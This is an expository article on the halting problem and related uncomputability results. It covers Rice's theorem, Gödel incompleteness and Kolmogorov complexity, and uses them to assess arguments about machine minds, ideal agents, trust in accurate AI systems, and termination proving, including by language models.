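# Uncomputability, artificial intelligence and ideal agents

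## The halting problem and what it proves

Computability theory is the branch of mathematical logic that studies which problems an algorithm can solve, given as much time and memory as it needs. Its founding results, from the 1930s, showed that no algorithm can solve every case of certain precisely stated problems, even though each case has a definite right answer. The best-known example is the halting problem, which is to decide, for any computer program and any input, whether the program eventually stops or runs forever.

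Present-day AI systems are computer programs, so these results apply to them, but the implications for machine intelligence are much less clear. Some writers have argued that no machine could match a human mind, others that nobody could ever fully check an AI system's behaviour, and others that the theorems have no practical bearing. Theorists have also deliberately defined ideal agents that no computer can run. The best known is AIXI, defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. Assessing these claims and agents requires knowing exactly what the halting theorem covers.

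### Programs and Turing machines

A program is a finite list of exact instructions. Proving that no program does a certain job requires a definition that covers every possible program. Turing (1936) gave one in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, now called the Turing machine. The machine has a finite number of internal states and an endless tape divided into squares, each of which is blank or holds one symbol. It scans one square at a time. A fixed table lists, for each combination of state and scanned symbol, what to write or erase, whether to move one square left or right, and which state comes next. Turing's first example has four states. It prints 0, moves right twice, prints 1, moves right twice, and repeats forever, writing 010101... on alternate squares.

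Turing then used a simple code to turn each table into a whole number. The four-state machine just described becomes a 47-digit number. Programs can therefore be put in a numbered list, and one program can take another as its input. Turing used this to design a universal Turing machine, a single machine that reproduces the output of any other machine described on its tape. An ordinary computer does the same job, except that its memory is finite.

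The Church-Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine, simple as it looks, can carry out every effective computation, meaning every computation that proceeds mechanically by exact instructions. This is not a theorem, because "mechanically" is an informal word, and Turing conceded that any argument for it had to appeal to intuition. His main argument starts from a person calculating on squared paper. The person can tell apart only finitely many symbols and can take in only a limited number of squares at a glance (nobody can distinguish 9999999999999999 from 999999999999999 without counting). Only finitely many states of mind matter to the calculation. If the work is broken into small enough steps, a Turing machine can carry out each one.

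The agreement between different definitions of computability is also evidence for the thesis. The logician Alonzo Church had defined "effective calculability" in quite different terms, and Turing outlined a proof that the two definitions agree. Mundici and Sieg (1998) note in *Computability theory* that further attempts at a definition kept arriving at the same class of functions. The thesis is about following rules, so it does not imply that everything a brain does is computable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, writers on the philosophy of mind misunderstand it particularly often.

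A function, or a yes/no question, is computable if some program always halts with the right answer. For questions the usual word is "decidable".

### The proof

Suppose a program D solves the halting problem. Given any program p and any input x, D always stops and correctly outputs whether p "halts" or "runs forever" on x. The proof uses D to build a program that D gets wrong.

1. Write a new program q that contains D as a subroutine. The input to q is the text of some program p.
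2. Have q run D on the pair (p, p), so that D gives its verdict on what p does when its input is its own text. There is nothing odd about such an input: programmers routinely run a compiler on its own source code.
3. If D outputs "halts", q goes into an endless loop. If D outputs "runs forever", q stops at once.
4. Now run q on its own text. If q halts, then D must have output "runs forever", and D was wrong. If q does not halt, then, since D always stops, q must be in its endless loop. D must therefore have output "halts", and D was wrong again.

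So D does not solve the halting problem, and because the argument does not depend on how D works, no program does. Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument. It takes any proposed universal method and builds an instance on which that method fails. The name comes from picturing a table with a row for every program and a column for every input. If D solved the halting problem, q would be a program that behaves differently from the first program on the first input, from the second program on the second input, and so on down the diagonal. It would then have no row, even though the table has a row for every program.

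Textbooks usually credit the theorem to Turing's 1936 paper. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, point out that the word "halt" does not occur there and that Turing designed his machines to run forever. He proved that it is undecidable whether a machine prints infinitely many digits (he called such a machine "circle-free") and whether a machine ever prints a given symbol. The familiar self-referential proof appears in a 1952 book by Stephen Kleene, and the name "halting problem" in a 1958 book by Martin Davis. Hamkins and Nenu still think it fair to give Turing qualified credit, because the symbol-printing question is essentially the halting problem. They also stress that the proof works for essentially any notion of a program, so changing the programming language or computer architecture does not make the problem decidable.

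### Every algorithm fails somewhere, but no instance defeats every algorithm

The theorem is that for every algorithm there is an instance on which it fails. There is no single instance on which every algorithm fails. A given program either halts on a given input or doesn't, so if one trivial program always prints "halts" and another always prints "runs forever", one of them is right about that instance. Perhaps nobody can tell which, but being computable requires only that a correct program exists.

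The same goes for any finite collection of instances, since a program can contain a table of the right answers. Each candidate for D therefore fails on infinitely many instances, because if it failed on only finitely many, adding a table of corrections would solve the halting problem.

A candidate can fail by giving a wrong answer or by giving none. Suppose a program C never gives a wrong answer but sometimes runs forever without answering. If we build q from C as before and run q on itself, either answer from C would be wrong. C therefore gives no answer, and q runs forever because it never gets past step 2. Anyone who knows that C is never wrong can work out that q runs forever and add this answer to C, but the same construction then produces a new q for which the enlarged program gives no answer.

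Some instances of the halting problem are easier than others. If a program halts, running it for long enough will show that it does. Hamkins and Nenu add that a program caught in a repeating loop can also be recognised, because it returns to an earlier configuration. The hard cases are programs that run forever without repeating themselves. For example, a program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes will halt if there is one. Goldbach's conjecture is that there is none, and mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted it since the eighteenth century. A correct D would settle the conjecture by determining whether this short program halts.

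### Reductions and Rice's theorem

Once one problem is known to be undecidable, reduction can be used to prove that others are too. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a computable translation that turns each instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. If the halting problem reduces to B, a program that solved B could also be used to solve the halting problem, so no program solves B. A reduction in the other direction, from B to the halting problem, would show only that B is no harder than the halting problem.

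The printing question is an easy case. We can alter any program so that it prints a special symbol just before it halts, and nowhere else. The altered program prints the symbol if and only if the original halts, so a general test for printing would also be a test for halting, which is impossible. Turing used the printing question to answer the *Entscheidungsproblem*, David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann's request for a method of deciding whether a given formula of logic is provable. *Teaching Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2023) gives a modern version that goes directly from halting to provability. A computable function translates a program and its inputs into an arithmetical sentence that is provable if and only if the program terminates on those inputs, so a test for provability would also be a test for halting.

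Rice's theorem, from Henry Gordon Rice's 1951 dissertation, extends the result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and some lack it, and no program can decide whether an arbitrary program has such a property. The proof is a reduction from the halting problem, as in *Theoretical Computer Science for the Working Category Theorist* (2017). Suppose the property is "outputs 0 on every input", and let g be a program that has it. Given any program p and input x, we can write a program r that first runs p on x, discards the result, and then runs g on r's own input. If p halts on x, r computes what g computes, so it has the property. If p runs forever on x, r never outputs anything, so it lacks the property. Testing r for the property would therefore reveal whether p halts on x.

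The same argument works for any other non-trivial property. (If programs that never output anything have the property, choose a g that lacks it and swap the test's yes and no answers.) Rice's theorem applies only to properties of the function a program computes. It is easy to check whether a program is longer than a thousand lines, or whether it stops within a hundred steps on a particular input. Like the halting theorem, Rice's theorem rules out a single test that works for all programs, but leaves open whether somebody can establish the property for a particular program.

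### From halting to Gödel's theorem

Kurt Gödel published his first incompleteness theorem in 1931, five years before Turing's paper, but the halting problem gives a much shorter proof of it. Oberhoff (2019) presents this proof in *Incompleteness Ex Machina*. A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference such that a program can check whether a given text is a valid proof. The system is sound if it proves only true sentences, and complete if, for every sentence, it proves either the sentence or its negation. Suppose some system that can express facts about programs were both sound and complete. To find out whether a program p halts on an input x, a program could check every possible text in order of length. Completeness guarantees that the search reaches a proof of "p halts on x" or of "p does not halt on x", and soundness guarantees that the proved sentence is true. This procedure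 would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no sound formal system of this kind is complete.

Oberhoff also constructs a sentence that the system can neither prove nor disprove. Let P be a program that takes a program A as input, searches for a proof that A does not halt on its own text, and halts if it finds one. Consider the sentence "P does not halt on P". If the system proved it, P would find the proof and halt, and the system would have proved something false. A sound system therefore does not prove the sentence. Then P searches forever, so the sentence is true, and a sound system does not prove its negation either.

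In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser replaced the assumption of soundness with a weaker one, consistency, which means that the system never proves both a sentence and its negation. In Oberhoff's computational version of Rosser's trick, the program searches for a proof that a program A halts on its own text and for a proof that it does not, then does the opposite of whichever it finds first. If the system could prove whether this program halts on its own text, it could also prove the opposite by writing out the program's finite search, so it would be inconsistent. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent system of this kind also cannot prove its own consistency.

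Unlike the halting theorem, incompleteness can limit what is provable about a single machine. Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson wrote down a Turing machine with 7,918 states. As Aaronson explains in *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*, this machine runs forever if a certain theory stronger than ZFC, the usual axioms for mathematics, is consistent. ZFC cannot prove that the machine runs forever, assuming ZFC is itself consistent. If the stronger theory is consistent, a trivial program that prints "runs forever" still answers correctly for this machine, even though ZFC cannot prove the answer correct. The limit also depends on the axioms, since adding the consistency of the stronger theory as an axiom makes the proof possible.

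### Kolmogorov complexity

A quantity can also be uncomputable. One example is the Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), which is the length of the shortest program that produces x on a fixed universal Turing machine. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits, because hardly any such record has a much shorter description. Changing the universal machine changes K by at most a constant, roughly the length of an interpreter that lets one machine run the other's programs.

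*Goedel's Incompleteness Theorem* (2021) starts from the fact that there are at most 2^L programs of length L. Adding these counts for lengths 0 to n − 1 gives at most 2^n − 1 programs shorter than n bits, but there are 2^n strings of n bits. At least one string of every length is therefore not the output of any program shorter than itself, so the complexity of strings has no upper limit.

Suppose a program could compute K. We could then use it to write another program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one whose complexity exceeds one million. Say this second program takes 10,000 bits, including the part that computes K, plus 20 bits to write one million in binary. Then a program of 10,020 bits prints a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can print. This is a contradiction, so no program computes K. The figure of 10,000 is only an illustration. If the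 part that computes K were longer, a larger threshold would restore the contradiction, since doubling the threshold adds just one bit to the program.

Gregory Chaitin's incompleteness theorem uses the same construction but replaces the computation of K with a search for proofs. For any sufficiently rich formal system (again assuming that it proves no falsehoods of this kind), there is a number L such that the system never proves that any particular string has a complexity greater than L. Yet all but finitely many strings have a complexity greater than L.

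### Degrees of uncomputability

K is uncomputable, but a program can approximate it from above. To estimate K(x), the program runs all programs in parallel, a few steps of each at a time, and records the length of the shortest one that has printed x so far. This length never increases, and it eventually equals K(x). We can't tell when it has reached K(x), because a shorter program that is still running may still print x. A number or function that a program can approximate from one side in this way is called semicomputable.

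A function is limit computable if a program's successive guesses settle on the right answer, again without any signal that they have settled. The guesses may go up and down before then. The halting problem is limit computable. A program can start with the guess "runs forever", simulate the program in question, and change the guess to "halts" if the simulation stops. The guess changes at most once and ends up right, but while it remains "runs forever" one cannot be sure it is final. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, compare such a program to an anytime algorithm, which a user can stop at any moment for a preliminary answer.

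The arithmetical hierarchy orders these cases by the quantifiers in their definitions. "Program p halts" means "there exists a step at which p stops", which logicians call level Σ₁. "Program p never halts" means "for all steps, p has not stopped", which is level Π₁. A program is circle-free in Turing's sense if for every number n there exists a stage by which it has printed at least n digits. This definition needs two quantifiers, which puts the circle-free problem at level Π₂. Hamkins and Nenu illustrate it with a program that prints a digit each time it finds a new pair of twin primes (primes two apart, such as 11 and 13). The program prints infinitely many digits exactly if there are infinitely many such pairs, which is an open question. No finite amount of watching could confirm either answer, whereas watching a halting program for long enough confirms that it halts.

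A question is limit-computable if one can write it in both two-quantifier forms, "for all ... there exists" and "there exists ... for all". Leike and Hutter note that this level, called Δ₂, is the highest that an ordinary Turing machine can even approach. The circle-free problem is harder, and even a halting oracle, a device that answers halting questions on demand and that nobody can build, could not decide it.

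### Finite machines and intractable problems

The halting problem is decidable for real computers because their memory is finite. A deterministic machine with n bits of memory and no outside input has at most 2^n possible states, provided those bits include everything that determines its next step. If it has not halted after 2^n steps, it has passed through 2^n + 1 states, counting the one it started in, so at least one state has occurred twice. Since each state determines the next, the machine will repeat the same cycle forever. Simulating the machine for 2^n steps is therefore enough to decide whether it halts.

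With 10 bits this takes at most 1,024 steps. With 50 bits it takes up to about 1.1 × 10^15 steps, or 13 days on a checker that simulates a billion steps a second. With 100 bits the same checker would need up to 40 trillion years, nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe. A million bits is 125 kilobytes, less than many photographs, and the maximum is then 2^1,000,000 steps, a number with 301,030 digits.

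This does not contradict the halting theorem, because the checker must store a copy of the machine and a step counter. It therefore needs more than n bits of memory, and a program q built around it would be too large to be one of the machines it covers. But the finite case offers very little practical reassurance.

The obstacle for a finite machine is intractability, which means that an algorithm exists but running it takes more time or memory than anyone has. Computability theory ignores such limits by design, and Mundici and Sieg use a separate concept, feasibility, to pick out the functions whose values one can actually determine. For example, perfect play in chess is computable by expanding the whole tree of possible games, but no computer will ever finish doing so.

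In planning under uncertainty, a small change to the problem can turn one kind of difficulty into the other, as the known results collected by Leike and Hutter show. If an agent can observe the full state of its surroundings, an algorithm can find the best plan in time that grows only as a power of the problem's size. If the agent observes only part of the state and plans for a limited number of steps, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it can be solved with a moderate amount of memory, but every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. If the number of steps is unlimited, this partially observed problem is undecidable.

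Faster hardware can solve larger instances of intractable problems, but it can't make undecidable problems decidable. Still, whether a problem is decidable is a poor guide to how hard a particular case is. Engineers use programs called termination provers to determine whether a good deal of real software halts. Whether a machine with 100 bits of memory halts is decidable, but finding out by simulation alone can take longer than the stars will last.

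## Arguments that machines cannot match human minds

Every program fails on some question, and every sound formal system that can express facts about programs leaves some truth unproved. Some philosophers and mathematicians have concluded from this that human minds are not machines. Their argument needs the further premise that people are not subject to these limits, and most of the debate is about whether anyone can defend that premise.

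### Turing's mathematical objection

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) called this argument the mathematical objection. The paper proposed testing a machine by whether an interrogator can tell its typed answers from a person's. In the objection, the interrogator describes a second machine and asks the first, "Will this machine ever answer 'Yes' to any question?" A diagonal argument gives a second machine that answers "Yes" if and only if the first has answered "No" to this question, so the first will answer wrongly or not at all.

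Turing replied briefly that nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of such limits. He did not want to dismiss the objection so easily, because catching a machine in a definite error does give people a feeling of superiority. But he noted that people often give wrong answers too, and that the interrogator has beaten only one machine. Another machine may answer the same question correctly, so the interrogator cannot beat all machines at once.

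The interrogator's victory is also less complete than it looks. If the first machine stays silent forever, the right answer is "No", but the interrogator cannot establish this by waiting. They could establish it if they knew that the first machine never makes a mistake, and the later versions of the argument all depend on knowledge of this kind.

Turing had already answered the objection three years earlier in *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947* (Turing, 1947), a talk to the London Mathematical Society about a computer he was designing. He imagined an opponent who points out that no machine can separate the provable formulas of certain logical systems from the unprovable ones. A machine built for the job must sometimes give no answer, whereas a mathematician would look for new methods of proof and ought eventually to decide any formula. Turing asked for "fair play": mathematicians make mistakes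 when they try new techniques and get another chance, so the machine should be allowed occasional wrong answers too. He concluded that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent", and that the theorems leave open how much intelligence a fallible machine may display.

Even a program that is allowed to make mistakes fails on infinitely many instances of the halting problem. This limit would separate people from machines only if people got all of those instances right, and there is no evidence that anyone does.

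### Lucas and Penrose

The philosopher Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued that Gödel's theorem refutes mechanism, the view that minds are a kind of machine. If he was right, then according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, it is impossible even in principle to build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as a human. His argument has six steps:

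1. Suppose that a person's mind is a machine. A machine is a concrete instance of a formal system, which we can call F.
2. F is consistent and can do simple arithmetic.
3. By Gödel's theorem there is a sentence G, which amounts to "F does not prove this sentence", and F does not prove it.
4. The person can see that G is true. *This is the step at which the person must know that F is consistent.*
5. The person can therefore do something that F cannot, so the person's mind is not F.
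6. The same reasoning works for any other consistent F, so the mind is not a machine at all.

In *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, a retrospect on his original paper, Lucas (2003) explained that the original was a response to Turing's 1950 article. He acknowledged that Turing's theorem is easier to prove and applies directly to machines, but he thought Gödel's theorem also brought in truth, because it yields a particular sentence that the machine cannot prove and that, in Lucas's view, a human can recognise as true.

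The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose made a similar case in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and developed it in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). The 1994 version is about computations that never stop:

1. Suppose that a program A captures every method mathematicians have for establishing that a computation runs forever. A halts on a given computation only when it has established this.
2. A is sound, meaning that it never halts on a computation that in fact stops.
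3. By a diagonal argument, there is a computation C that does exactly what A does when A examines C.
4. If A halted on C, then C would stop too, and A would have made a mistake. So A does not halt on C, and C runs forever.
5. Mathematicians can follow this reasoning, so they know that C runs forever. *This is the step at which they must know that A is sound.*
6. Mathematicians therefore know something that A does not establish, so A does not capture all their methods.

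Penrose concluded from this that mathematicians do not rely on an algorithm they know to be sound. They could still be machines if their algorithm were unsound, or if it were sound but they could not tell. Penrose found both possibilities implausible and proposed that the brain uses some physical process that no computer can simulate.

### Knowing that the system is consistent

Hilary Putnam gave the standard reply in 1960. Gödel's theorem shows that if F is consistent, then G is true. A person can prove this conditional, but so can F, because the proof uses only simple arithmetic. To assert G itself, the person has to know that F is consistent. Gödel's second theorem implies that F cannot prove this, but nothing in the argument shows that the person can prove it either.

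Even a small, familiar formal system can seem obviously consistent when it is not. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, thought his own axioms were consistent until Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from them in 1902. A formal system equivalent to a human brain would presumably be enormously more complicated than Frege's, and nobody would have designed it to be readable. A person reading it would have little reason to be confident that it never proves a contradiction.

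Lucas defended his argument by claiming that people are fundamentally consistent. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, whereas people try to remove contradictions they notice in their beliefs. But a machine could also withdraw conclusions when it finds a contradiction. The beliefs it eventually settles on would then be limit computable, and they need not be the theorems of any formal system. Gödel's theorem would not apply to such a machine in the way Lucas's argument requires. Also, no one, including the machine, would know in advance that its settled beliefs are consistent.

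Paul Benacerraf showed in 1967 that the argument supports a limit on self-knowledge. If I am a machine, then I cannot both know which machine I am and know that this machine is consistent. This limit is compatible with being a machine, and it does not conflict with anything we know about ourselves, because people do not have a listing of their own program.

Penrose's 1994 book contains a second argument, which tries to avoid inspecting the system F. I suppose that I am F. I know that my mathematical reasoning is sound, so under this supposition I know that F is sound, and that F remains sound when we add the statement "I am F" to it. I can then assert the Gödel sentence of this enlarged system. But the enlarged system contains everything I can conclude from the supposition, so it would prove its own Gödel sentence. A sound system cannot do this, so the supposition must be false.

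David Chalmers replied in 1995 that the contradiction in Penrose's argument comes from claiming to know one's own soundness. If I believed the sentence "I will never believe this sentence," it would be false. So if I am certain that all my beliefs of this kind are true, I can conclude that I will never believe it. But that conclusion is the sentence itself, so I have proved it and now believe it, which is a contradiction. This reasoning does not assume that I am a computer. Human mathematical reasoning may be sound, but humans cannot be certain of it in the way Penrose's argument requires.

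Solomon Feferman, a logician who also reviewed *Shadows of the Mind*, objected to the step from minds to formal systems. He thought the argument confused how a mathematician's mind works with everything it can prove. He also pointed out that some principles of mathematics are open-ended. A mathematician who accepts proof by induction accepts it for any property that comes up later, including ones nobody can yet express. A mind could therefore follow a finite set of rules without being tied to one formal system with a fixed language, contrary to what Lucas's first step assumes.

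An actual person proves only finitely many theorems in a lifetime, and for any finite list of theorems there is a program that prints it, so the argument must be about an idealised mathematician who has unlimited time and memory and never makes mistakes. Kashtan (2020), in *Diagonal Anti-Mechanist Arguments*, quotes Stewart Shapiro's verdict that, with so many idealisations involved, no plausible version of mechanism is precise enough for the incompleteness theorems to refute. Kashtan remarks that this should give mechanists little comfort, since they would like to show that mechanism is true, not that it is too vague to refute.

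### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel himself drew a weaker conclusion than Lucas. In a 1951 lecture, he argued that either the human mind surpasses every machine even within pure mathematics, or there are mathematical problems that no human mind could ever solve, or both. Philosophers call this Gödel's disjunction.

The argument assumes that every sentence of arithmetic an idealised mathematician could prove is true. If some machine can list exactly these sentences, they are the theorems of a sound formal system. Such a system is incomplete, so there is a sentence that it neither proves nor disproves. The mathematician cannot settle this sentence either, so it is absolutely undecidable, meaning beyond all humanly possible proof. If no machine can list the sentences, the mathematician surpasses every machine. The argument does not require her to recognise that a particular machine produces only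 truths.

Gödel was inclined to believe that the mind surpasses machines, because he doubted that there are absolutely undecidable problems. His theorem does not supply that part. The philosopher Peter Koellner has analysed what can be proved here by writing down explicit principles for three notions: what is true, what an idealised mathematician can know, and what a machine can list. The principles include, for example, that whatever she knows is true and that she knows the logical consequences of what she knows. From them one can prove the disjunction. Koellner then used results by William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson to show that the principles do not yield the conclusion of Lucas and Penrose:

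- The idealised mathematician cannot know, of any specific machine, that it lists exactly what she can know. This is a precise form of Benacerraf's point.
- It is consistent with the principles that some machine does list exactly what she can know.
- It is even consistent with basic principles of this kind that she knows some such machine exists, as long as she does not know which one it is.

Someone might still establish that minds surpass machines by adding a new principle about human knowledge. The argument would then depend on that principle, which would need support independent of Gödel's theorem.

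### The mind as a halting oracle

Eric Holloway's *Human intelligence as a halting oracle* defends Jonathan Bartlett's suggestion that we model the human mind as a halting oracle. The article appeared on Mind Matters, a site that promotes human exceptionalism. An obvious objection is that people cannot say whether a program searching for a counterexample to an unsolved conjecture will halt. Holloway answers that the mind could be a partial oracle, which solves an infinite, undecidable part of the halting problem but not all of it.

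Partial oracles are mathematically coherent, because the problem a full oracle solves is still undecidable after we remove one instance. Holloway also suggests how one might detect an oracle. Someone could look for a useful piece of software by searching through all programs for one that produces the desired result. Programs that never halt make this search very slow, and an oracle that recognised some of them would speed it up. He thinks we could therefore infer an oracle's involvement as the best explanation of a successful search.

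This inference is weak, because ordinary programs can also recognise many non-halting programs. A termination prover would also speed up the search. Even if a person beat every existing termination prover, the simplest explanation would be that the person used a better method that nobody had yet programmed. A finite record of correct answers never requires an oracle, since a program can store those answers in a table.

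A finite test could count against computability only if the answers held more information than the person could be storing. Suppose someone could say correctly, for every program up to n bits long, whether it halts. Running the ones that halt would then reveal a string that no program up to n bits long produces, so no machine with a description much shorter than n bits could supply all those answers. In his 1947 lecture, Turing guessed that the brain stores around ten billion bits. If a description of a person is roughly that long, the test would have to cover programs more than ten billion bits long, and there are far too many of them to ask about. The answers would also be hard to check, because confirming that a program runs forever requires the ability being tested. More realistic evidence would be an independently confirmed physical process in the brain that no program can simulate,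 together with an account of how it produces correct answers. Bartlett's proposal, as Holloway presents it, includes neither.

### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

A recent theorem replaces the claim that people know a machine to be consistent with an explicit assumption. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, posted a preprint in September 2025 that claimed an incompatibility between the three properties in its title. The version in the proceedings of the 2026 Symposium on Foundations of Responsible Computing, by Panigrahy and Sharan, in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, renamed two of them. Its definitions cover systems that may answer a question or abstain by outputting "don't know":

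- A system is *accurate* if it never gives a false answer. If it answers at random, every answer that has any chance of appearing must be correct.
- A system is *trusted* by a group of people if everyone in the group assumes that it is accurate.
- A system has *human-level reasoning* if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to an instance of the task, the system has some chance of solving that instance too.

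The theorem is that no system has all three properties. In the main example, the task is to decide whether a program is "well-behaved", meaning that it halts on every input. The proof is simplest for a system A that always stops and does not use randomness:

1. Write a program G that asks A whether G is well-behaved. If A outputs "well-behaved", G goes into an endless loop. Otherwise G returns 0 and stops.
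2. If A outputs "well-behaved", then G loops and A has given a false answer. So if A is accurate, it does not output "well-behaved".
3. G therefore returns 0 and stops, which means that it *is* well-behaved.
4. Anyone who trusts A can follow these steps and conclude that G is well-behaved. Since A can never output this, it lacks human-level reasoning.

To cover systems that use randomness or sometimes run forever, Panigrahy and Sharan give G two inputs, a program P and a step-by-step record of A's computation. G checks whether the record is a valid run of A that ends by classifying P as well-behaved. If it is, G runs P on the same two inputs and returns something different from P's output. Otherwise it returns 0. Checking a finite record always ends, and if A is accurate, any P it classifies as well-behaved will halt, so G always halts. If there were a record in which A classifies G itself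 as well-behaved, then G, given its own text and that record, would have to return something different from what it returns. No such record exists, so A has no chance of correctly classifying G.

The proof is correct, but its significance depends heavily on the definitions. An accurate system must never make a mistake, as in Turing's remark about infallible machines, so the theorem does not apply to a system that gets one answer in a billion wrong. Panigrahy and Sharan partly relax this requirement. They call a system calibrated if, whenever its probability of answering "halts" is above zero, that probability is within 0.25 of the program's real probability of halting. For every calibrated system that always stops, there is a program that provably halts with probability at least 0.99 but on which the system always abstains.

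The human's advantage comes from trusting A. The human proves only that G is well-behaved if A is accurate, which is Putnam's conditional again, and then assumes that A is accurate. If that assumption is wrong, the human's conclusion may be false. A second AI system that made the same assumption could reach the same conclusion by the same steps, so the advantage does not depend on being human. Suppose instead that G consulted a mathematician named Alice, who never gave a false answer. Colleagues who trusted her could prove that G is well-behaved, but she could not say so without making the claim false, so by the same standard she would lack human-level reasoning.

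Panigrahy and Sharan say that, unlike Lucas and Penrose, they do not claim that humans can outdo every AI system. They also note that a system subject to the theorem could still solve a vast number of interesting instances. Training a new system to handle G does not escape the theorem, because another such program exists for the new system. But this is Turing's sequence of ever cleverer machines, and it does not give humans a lasting advantage.

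They also prove versions for planning and for finding a route through a network. In the network result, the obstacle is time rather than undecidability, since an exhaustive search would settle the question. For any size T, a short program defines a finite network in which a certain point cannot be reached. People who trust the system have a short proof of this, but the system must output "don't know" unless it runs for nearly T steps.

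The preprint used "safe" for what the 2026 version calls "accurate", and "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for "human-level reasoning", but the core proof is the same. "Safe" meant only that a system gives no false answers, so the preprint's claim that no safe and trusted system can be an AGI sounds misleadingly like a finding about dangerous AI. A system that helped to build a weapon would have counted as safe if it always told the truth. The preprint also described trust as scientific acceptance that a system is safe, which suggests established knowledge. The 2026 version defines trust as an assumption held by particular people, which is all the proof uses.

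### The argument from complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith reach a stronger conclusion by a different route in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023). They argue that AGI is impossible because nobody can model the brain mathematically. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, a reply by a computer scientist and philosopher, reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

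1. AI applies mathematics to modelling the functions of the human brain.
2. The brain is a complex system.
3. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. No mathematical model can predict a complex system in this way.
5. Human-level machine intelligence is therefore impossible.

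Landgrebe and Smith use "complex system" to mean, among other things, a system whose behaviour depends on more than its last few steps and which we cannot average over space and time without losing information. They claim that the impossibility is mathematical, and cite the halting problem as an example of this kind of impossibility. Rapaport mainly objects that they offer no comparable proof. Their evidence is that no *known* kind of mathematics predicts complex systems, and they appeal to the opinions of physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg to rule out future kinds. The halting theorem, by contrast, covers every possible program, including those that nobody has thought of.

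Rapaport also rejects the premise that AGI requires emulating a brain. Most AI researchers want a system that behaves intelligently, whether or not it works the way a brain does. Human intelligence varies, and a machine only has to fall within the human range. It does not need to make perfect predictions, since people do not make them either. Landgrebe and Smith, for example, ask for self-driving cars that are as reliable as a mathematical proof. Human drivers are far less reliable than that, and a sensible standard is whether the cars have fewer serious accidents than people do.

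One of their supporting claims was that nobody could even begin to collect the data needed to train a neural network to respond appropriately to any given conversation as a whole. This now looks doubtful. Rapaport observed in July 2023 that ChatGPT arguably did respond in this way, although he denied that it understood what it was saying.

Landgrebe and Smith warn that the results of even an approximate model will deviate exponentially from reality, which is a real obstacle to forecasting what a particular brain will do next. But a machine can be intelligent without predicting any particular person. In his 1950 paper, Turing answered a similar objection, which rests on the fact that the nervous system is not a digital machine. He compared the nervous system to a differential analyser, an analogue calculating device whose exact output a digital computer could not predict. If asked for the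 value of π, the computer could still choose at random between 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with suitable probabilities, and an interrogator would find it very difficult to tell the two machines apart.

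## Solvable cases of the halting problem

A solvable case of the halting problem is a restricted set in which one program can correctly decide every instance, even if it fails on instances outside the set. Every finite set is a solvable case, but the useful ones are infinite. Termination provers handle these by searching for a proof that a loop must end or that it cannot.

### Proving that a loop ends or runs forever

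A loop can find the greatest common divisor of two positive whole numbers, a and b, by repeatedly subtracting the smaller from the larger until they are equal. Starting from 48 and 18, the pair becomes (30, 18), (12, 18), (12, 6) and (6, 6), and the loop stops.

We can prove that the loop stops for every positive pair by tracking the sum a + b. Both numbers stay positive, because the loop only subtracts a smaller number from a larger one. Each pass therefore lowers the sum by at least one, and the sum can never fall below 2, so the loop must stop. In the example, the sum goes 66, 48, 30, 18, 12. Computer scientists call a quantity like this a ranking function. The proof covers infinitely many inputs, which no number of test runs could do. A termination prover typically tries expressions of a simple form, such as weighted sums of the variables, and uses a constraint solver to search for weights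 that work.

The proof fails if a can be zero or negative. If a = −1 and b = 5, for example, each pass of the loop subtracts −1 from b, which becomes 6, then 7, then 8, and so on. No state ever repeats, so a check for exact repetition would not detect the infinite loop. But whenever a is at most zero and b is positive, the loop runs again and leaves both conditions true. A set of states like this, which the program can enter but never has to leave, is called a recurrent set, and finding one proves non-termination. In a language where b is a 32-bit number, b could not grow forever, and the prover would have to account for overflow.

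For some short loops, nobody has found either kind of proof. One such loop starts with a positive whole number n, halves it if it is even, replaces it with 3n + 1 if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. Starting from 6, the loop goes through 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Starting from 27, it climbs as high as 9,232 and takes 111 steps. The Collatz conjecture is that the loop stops for every positive starting number. The number n is not a ranking function, because it sometimes rises. If the conjecture is true, the number of steps left is a ranking function, but proving that this number is always finite is the same as proving the conjecture. To refute the conjecture, someone would have to find a starting number from which the sequence grows forever or enters a cycle that does not include 1.

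### Language models on termination

Termination proving used to be done with specialised tools. In 2025 researchers at Meta released CWM, a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) trained partly on step-by-step records of running Python programs. Copet, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025) tested it in *CWM* on 115 Python programs that terminate and 115 that don't. To claim that a program runs forever, the model had to name an input, and the claim counted if the program was non-terminating and was still running on that input after five seconds. CWM and another model, Qwen3-32B, each got about 94% right when they could write out their reasoning first. When they had to answer immediately, they got 37% and 49%, worse than always answering "terminates".

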